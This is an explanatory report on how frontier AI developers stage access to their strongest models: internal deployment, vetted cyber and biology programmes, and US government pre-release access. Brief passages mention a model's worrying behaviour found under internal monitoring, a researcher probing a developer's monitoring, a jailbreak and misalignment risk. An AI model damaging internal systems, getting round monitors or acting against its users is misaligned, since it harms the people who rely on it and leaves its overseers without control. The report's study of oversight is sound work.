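# Who gets the most capable AI models first, and what that means for oversight

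## The stages between training and general release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give different groups access at different times, or give them different versions, a practice called staged access. Their own staff use a new model first, followed by some mix of outside testers, government agencies and chosen customers, and then the public. Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of a model it called only "Model 2". The model appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold, and Anthropic had no current plans to release it.

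OpenAI set the precedent for staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company published the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, citing the risk of misuse, then released them in steps until the full model came out in November. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-2 was harmless in retrospect but that the caution was reasonable, because OpenAI did not yet know what the model could do.

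OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before launching it in March 2023, and spent that time testing and adjusting it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites those months as early evidence that companies sometimes use their best models long before customers can. Unlike in 2019, when the public could read about the versions it was not getting, OpenAI had not officially confirmed in late 2022 that GPT-4 existed. By August 2025, months of internal use were normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

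### From training to open weights

What a user gets at each stage depends on the model version and how they access it. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Companies then add safeguards: further training to refuse harmful requests, filters that block risky exchanges, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. They also keep a helpful-only version, which complies with any request, for research and to measure how dangerous the model could be.

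Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines and alter it at will. When customers use an API, their software sends requests to the company's servers, so the company can filter and log what passes through. A product can narrow access further, since users reach the model only through the task the product performs.

The usual order is below, though companies skip stages and let them overlap.

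| Stage | Who has access | Version | Means | What people outside can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers, the company's AI agents, some contractors | Unfinished snapshots, including helpful-only ones | Weights and internal tools | Only what the company reports |
| Internal deployment | Staff and AI agents | Often reduced safeguards | Internal tools, sometimes with control over settings | Company reports and leaks |
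| Outside evaluation | Bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute | With safeguards, without them, or both | Usually an API, sometimes internal documents | Testers see their own results; the public sees what they publish |
| Government access | Agencies that test or use the model | Depends on the purpose | API or a government cloud | Officials, sometimes under secrecy |
| Trusted partners | Organisations that the company picks | Fewer limits on the agreed work | Mostly an API | Partners see their own use |
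| Verified tiers | Applicants who pass checks | Reduced safeguards in one field | API or product | The entry rules are public; the use is not |
| General release | Any customer | Full safeguards | App or API | Users, researchers, journalists and rivals can all try the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Whatever safeguards the downloader keeps | Weights | Anyone can examine the model; nobody can see all its uses |

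Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went through most of these stages in 2026. Early signs in training pointed to a large jump in ability. For the first time, Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, according to the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards). The review looked for signs that the model might damage internal systems. It found no reason to stop, and internal use began on 24 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights that the most worrying behaviour came to light only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Internal deployment was therefore a longer and harder test than the review,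 and it took place on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

The public learned that Mythos existed a month into this period, from a data leak that Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. It then gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work only, under the name Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

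Since then Anthropic has sold one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable is available to everyone, with filters that Anthropic set wide enough to block some harmless requests too. Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations, with looser filters in the field for which Anthropic has approved them. All enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses and proposes repairs for a person to review.

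In the summary of its September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but in the section on testing it says the model has none. A test result for "Mythos 5.1" may therefore be for a version that even approved customers do not get.

The order does not always hold. In November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day, with Mythos open to applicants through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). US public sector security teams got Mythos 5.2 three weeks later on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Officials using that service therefore got access after the public had Fable. Government testers, however, often get models before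 the public does, and US Executive Order 14409 singles out models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Open weights come last in the table because a developer cannot take them back. Some developers normally release their models this way. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and the business reporter 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, put its coding and agent abilities close to those of Fable 5. A strong model can therefore be available to anyone while a rival company is still deciding which customers to approve for its own.

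### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They also ask who has access and what the system does. Access may extend to the whole company, certain teams, or a few leaders, and other AI systems may also be users. The work ranges from answering an employee's questions to running projects independently, with permission to read, add to, and deploy the company's code.

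Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. They explain that the setting matters because customers get metered and logged access to a model with filters on, while an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other systems, or let it launch training runs.

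Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that a company uses for "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes its own AI research, development or infrastructure. They base the definition on the task and reject the word "exclusively". Their list of such work covers AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core systems.

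The two definitions can classify the same work differently. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Suppose an engineer uses such a model to write training code the day before it goes on sale and again the day after. Under the Apollo definition, only the first day counts as internal deployment, although the engineer, the code and the model's permissions are the same on both. Under the definition by task, both days count. A subtle error in the code would do equal damage on either day. If "exclusively" in the Apollo definition is read strictly, internal deployment would end as soon as one outside partner got access, which for Mythos Preview was well before general release.

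The Apollo definition is still useful because, when only staff can use a model, outsiders have little chance to measure its abilities and so cannot judge how much harm a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues accept this and propose a separate name for these models, "unreleased models". Their own definition would leave out a staff-only model that only drafted marketing copy, though they think it very likely that companies also use staff-only models for privileged tasks.

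For oversight, it is clearest to define internal deployment as any use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, and to treat whether outsiders can also use the model as a separate question.

### Knowing, testing and stopping

Oversight of a model has three parts: knowing that it exists, being able to test it, and being able to stop or change its use. People with access to a model often have only one or two of these.

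The public can read about Model 2 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) but cannot try it. The report includes notes on unreleased models and a section on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. This information came late, because the report covers the period up to 15 July and Anthropic did not publish it until 14 August. It also depended on Anthropic choosing to name the model. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do, or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

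Testing depends heavily on the company's consent. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research, the company gave it a non-public document in addition to the published evidence (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR has had more access in other arrangements. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. They also report that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR work with their strongest in-house models for a joint assessment that METR published in May 2026. Companies can also refuse. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest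 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An evaluator who finds a problem can report it and recommend a remedy, but cannot halt the model's use.

A body that did none of the testing can have the power to stop a model's use. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's general release, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' system card. Customers, by contrast, could test Fable 5 only with its safeguards on and while it was available, and they had no power to stop others from using it. Open weights completely separate the ability to test a model from the power to stop its use, because nobody can recall a model that everyone can examine.

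During internal deployment, the company is usually the only party with all three. For instance, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused some higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most of its staff's use of AI agents.

Even a developer can lose track of how its own models are used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the models its outside contractors used, across some 133 million exchanges. About 50,000 contractors reportedly had this access. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logs, so normal monitoring missed the fault for nearly a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse. For most of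 a year, this wide access to less restricted models gave nobody any oversight of them.

People disagree about who should get new models first. Some argue that vetted users, especially those who defend computer systems, should get early access so they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Others want governments to see new models first, because a model may threaten national security and officials should not have to learn of it from a launch or a leak. A third group is less concerned with the order in which outsiders get access than with the developers, who have it before anyone else, and wants rules on how they use their own models. A fourth group wants companies to release a model to the public before they build further systems on it in private.

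## The case for giving vetted users a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a stronger model, or the same model with fewer restrictions. Their case starts with software security. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the maintainers who want to repair it and the criminals who want to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls such work "inherently dual use" and concludes that public models should block most of it, but that defenders should still have the most powerful tools.

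Giving defenders a model first matters because once maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the new version, a criminal with an equally good model can no longer exploit it. If both sides get the model on the same day, defenders have to fix each flaw before criminals can exploit it. Anthropic therefore talks of giving defenders "a head start". OpenAI makes the same case in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It predicts attacks of unprecedented speed and scale, some fully autonomous, and wants defenders everywhere to have frontier models before that happens.

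### From fifty partners to open applications

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The company expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to build equally capable models soon. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own code and on open-source code, which volunteers often maintain.

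Anthropic covered partners' early costs with up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also said it would build new safeguards, try them on a less dangerous model, and eventually offer Mythos-class models to all its users.

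On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion brought in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic still thought the group was far too small, since hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

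In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had lowered its requirement for precision. In early June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it admitted that Fable 5's strong safeguards also blocked harmless work.

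Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber restrictions. A programmer who never works on security would hardly notice the difference between the two versions, but a security researcher using Fable would get the older model for much of a day's work.

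The US export-control directive took both models offline in June, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a finished result, such as a patch. In August, the company therefore tried a different way to widen access. It put Mythos 5 behind Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and began building it into other firms' security tools. This approach controls what the model outputs, so it relies less on judging the person who uses it. Anthropic still needs to know whose code a customer is scanning, because a list of unrepaired flaws in somebody else's software could help an attacker.

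Anthropic relaxed the public version's restrictions in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone may now use Fable to look for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) still go to Opus models. So do requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first. On 6 October, Anthropic opened the Mythos models to applicants in three tiers and assigned Glasswing's existing members to the highest.

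### Who gets in and what the companies log

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to the company's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks and exploit research. The table below shows the terms of both schemes in December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and an OpenAI help page.

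| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, account security | Mythos for malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also proof of expertise, staff background checks, controlled devices and networks | Penetration testing and exploit development |
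| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a review with the US government | Attacks on critical infrastructure with the owner's permission, and the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, and a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
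| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general ones |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. An independent researcher needs a paid account, a government photo ID, a description of the work and possibly a live selfie. Individuals could therefore apply for the successor to Mythos Preview six months after access to that model was limited to about fifty organisations. Anthropic requires more from applicants who want to practise attacks. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year in business, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

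Anthropic enforces the technical security conditions in its own software, which keeps a customer's workspace inactive until it meets them. For other conditions, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the applicant's declaration. In every tier, it forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Approval covers one field at a time, so a security team with Mythos is still subject to the full biology safeguards. Biologists were limited to Opus models in August, when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a life sciences scheme set up with the US government. That scheme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards that allow research and drug development, while Mythos's other restrictions stay in place. Anthropic's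 stated aim is to speed up biomedical research. This is a different reason from giving defenders a head start, because nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the way that a maintainer patches a program.

OpenAI has a biology scheme too. *Trusted access for life sciences* restricts customers' use to legitimate, institutionally authorised research that they described in their application, such as vaccine development or public health work.

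In cybersecurity, OpenAI offered wider access from the start. In April 2026, while about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* also presented Daybreak as a more open alternative to Mythos.

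Anthropic relaxes only the filters, while OpenAI also changes the model's training. In August, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main general model, but left the trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to refuse less and do better at specialised tasks.

OpenAI measured the effect with its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue helps with everyday defensive work but makes almost no difference to the most dangerous requests. The cyber model was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. Much of what Red customers gain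 is therefore permission to use skills the general model already has.

OpenAI restricts access to its newest models further. Blue users get GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red customers can have those safeguards relaxed. Red customers need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Both companies monitor vetted users. Since June Anthropic has required customers of all Mythos-class models, including the public Fable, to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. By default, its verification programme also requires that people can review what the automated monitors flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud. Automated monitoring continues there, but by default the customer does any human review. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls and does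 not automatically exempt Daybreak users from data retention. In each case the seller or the customer holds the records, so an outside evaluator who wanted to know what vetted users do with these models would have to ask one of them.

Google DeepMind has also restricted early access. In October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users had access to the model. A limited release like this is not necessarily a head start for defenders, since companies also start with a few users to find faults or because they are short of computing capacity. Anthropic brought Fable 5 to its subscription plans in stages because it was short of capacity.

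### What has to be true for the argument to hold

The argument depends on five premises: the capability is dangerous if everyone has access to it, defenders can use the extra time, vetting keeps attackers out, no rival will soon release an equally capable model, and the delay is temporary.

There is good evidence for the danger. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance, and Anthropic argues that models like it sharply reduce the expertise an attacker needs. But Anthropic has since narrowed what it considers too dangerous to share. In April it kept the model from the public. In June it released the model with nearly all security work blocked, and by September it let everyone search for flaws and mainly withheld help with exploiting them. The original restriction may have been broader than necessary, although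 Anthropic could hardly have known that before building and testing the filters.

Defenders need to use a head start to fix flaws as well as find them, because an unfixed flaw is still open to the next person who finds it. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and by June Anthropic considered checking, reporting and patching them to be the bottleneck. A longer head start helps only if maintainers can keep up, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help them. The credits pay for more work by Claude, which can write patches, but people still have to review them.

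Vetting has to check more than an applicant's identity, because an approved user may turn out to be dishonest, lose control of an account, or face a government that demands access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusing an applicant, including a legal environment in which someone could compel access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. These grounds are sensible, but measuring how often the checks fail would require knowing how many approved accounts were later found to be misusing the model. Fifty well-known organisations are easy to check and monitor, but doing the same for the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic wants to reach would be harder.

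OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment, when the model acts against its user's intentions, as well as through misuse. Identity checks don't address misalignment, which can cause harm even when the user is honest. To reduce this risk, OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and encourages them to let an automatic reviewer examine risky actions before the model carries them out.

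Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI may already have one. In Anthropic's comparison of results on simulated cyberattacks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the scores are only roughly comparable because each company used different tasks. OpenAI also vets the users of its cyber model, so that model does not end the defenders' lead.

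The head start would end if someone released an equally capable model with open weights. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reportedly comes close to Fable 5 in coding. That doesn't prove it is also good at hacking, but Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its coding and reasoning. The case for a head start therefore depends on rivals being close enough that the security work is urgent, but not so close that vetted users have no time to do it. A forecast that rivals would catch up in six to twelve months meets both conditions, but that window has now begun.

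For most purposes, the delay ended nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class. But Fable blocks some security work, and there is no set date for when other users will be able to do it. Anthropic now describes its tiers as covering "new models moving forward". When it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day, vetted users got fewer restrictions but no earlier access.

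For these skills, the head start has become more like a permanent licence. There are reasonable arguments for this, since societies also restrict explosives and certain drugs to people with a professional need. But a licensing system has to keep attackers out for as long as it lasts, and its operators cannot excuse its flaws by citing a short emergency.

### When the seller does the vetting

The main objection to these programmes is that the company selling the model also chooses its customers and checks their conduct. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had privately lobbied Anthropic for two months for Mythos Preview, which more than 200 companies and governments had received by June. Access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent and data. Glasswing's launch partners included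 CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, whose security products compete with those of firms not on the list.

The seller's interests can distort its decisions about who gets access. It earns money from each customer it admits, and more from large ones, so it has a reason to overlook doubts about them. It also has a reason to turn away a company that might become a rival. After admitting a customer, the seller decides whether a suspicious pattern of use justifies giving up the revenue. Axios concluded that selective access lets the two companies present themselves as careful while making money from their most powerful models.

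OpenAI replies that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, though individuals do need a paid plan. It says it weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion leaves OpenAI plenty of room for judgement, and a large security vendor will meet it more easily than a small newcomer.

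Anthropic charges no premium for the restricted model, Mythos 5.2. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same prices that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists for the public model. Anthropic also publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. These measures make favouritism easier to spot, although rejected applicants can appeal only to Anthropic. The company also reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

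Both companies can also defend their role on practical grounds, because they know their models best, they already hold the usage records, and in April no public body was ready to vet hundreds of organisations within weeks. These reasons better justify letting a company start a vetting programme than letting it run one indefinitely. Anthropic seemed to accept this when it launched Glasswing and suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be ideal for such work in the medium term. But in October it moved Glasswing's members into its own verification programme. The US government now helps to review applicants for the highest tier, while for the other two Anthropic sets the criteria, approves the customers and decides who has broken the rules.

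## The case for governments seeing new models first

A government can use early access to a model in ways that a company cannot. It can test the model against attacks that only its intelligence agencies know about, and it can warn hospitals, banks and power companies whether or not they are the developer's customers. It also makes no money from choosing which firms get early access. The US administration made a version of this case in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

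The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the country's lead in AI to its refusal to burden companies with regulation, but concedes that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" that agencies must handle together. Its stated policy is to work with industry to harden government and private computer systems, to protect American technology from theft, and to keep developing the country's own AI. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, was blunter. He said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming everyone, but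 granted that the warning had some truth to it.

Much of the order is about defence. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which AI companies are unlikely to prioritise as launch partners. The order also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury runs it with other agencies, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop different groups from scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which to fix first. This addresses the patching bottleneck that Project Glasswing ran into in the spring.

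Officials had been considering for at least a month whether the government should see new models first. In early May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release. The order follows that plan. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30. Anthropic has been releasing a new version of Fable every two or three months, so a 90-day wait could have lasted until the next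 version was almost ready.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, on access to new models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process below. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

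| Step | Who acts | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The three departments develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities | What the tests measure and where the threshold lies |
| Designation | A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model"; the NSA director decides after consulting other officials | How long the decision takes, and how to contest it |
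| Government access | The developer provides the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Which agencies may use it, and for what |
| Choice of partners | The developer and the government select early users together | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
| Wider release | The developer | Nothing: officials get no power to refuse |

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which can be long before general release. Mythos Preview predates the order but illustrates the timing. Anthropic's staff began using it widely on 24 February, and the company's partners got it on 7 April. With the full 30 days, the government would have had the model from about 8 March, almost two weeks after the staff and three months before the public got Fable 5.

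The government therefore gets access before other outsiders, but after the developer's own staff. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but the 30-day access period depends on a planned release. If the company never plans one, as with Anthropic's Model 2 in August, the period never begins, however heavily its staff use the model. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens or doing AI research would not qualify.

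The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later section states that the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government in court. A company that the NSA director wrongly designates, or a hospital that officials leave off a partner list, could not sue under the order.

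### June to October 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traced the decision to an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The article criticised the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had begun to rely on the model. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

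On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with safeguards against hacking, stayed offline. There is a case for restoring the more dangerous version first, though critics found it odd. If officials believed that users could defeat Fable's safeguards, a stronger model limited to a few known organisations was a smaller risk than a weaker one open to millions. That reasoning depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which was the focus of Stamos' criticism.

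On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. OpenAI had judged that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. OpenAI went along with the request, but AsiaOne reported that the company did not want this sort of government vetting to become "the long-term default".

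The accounts differ on whether officials approved those 20 customers or were only told about them. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, while AsiaOne described them as customers whom the administration had approved. The wider launch looks more like a case of permission, since Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then the limited preview had lasted 12 days, well within the 30 that the order allows. But the departments had not yet finished the framework, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no agreed rules to rely on in June.

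CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews republished the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be true, because officials can control a list of early users without ruling on the eventual release. The White House launched the clearinghouse that same week, about two weeks after the order's deadline.

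The departments met their other deadline, 1 August, but the result is secret. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the framework, but the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also listed Microsoft as a participant and reported that only the companies taking part would see the details.

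Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would cover the top closed models from US developers and exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

The dispute spread to the UK in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Until that report, bypassing the institute had looked like Anthropic's own decision. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan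 (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

Meanwhile, the administration was telling companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord applies during training as well as after release, so on paper it covers models that the order's 30-day period would miss. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police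 yourselves". In private, the administration was also asking companies to keep their models from British officials.

It dropped that request within weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

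### The position in November and December

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, more than ten weeks after its completion. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article of 13 October (Conner, 2026), listed points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The British reversal settled the last point for Britain, at least for now.

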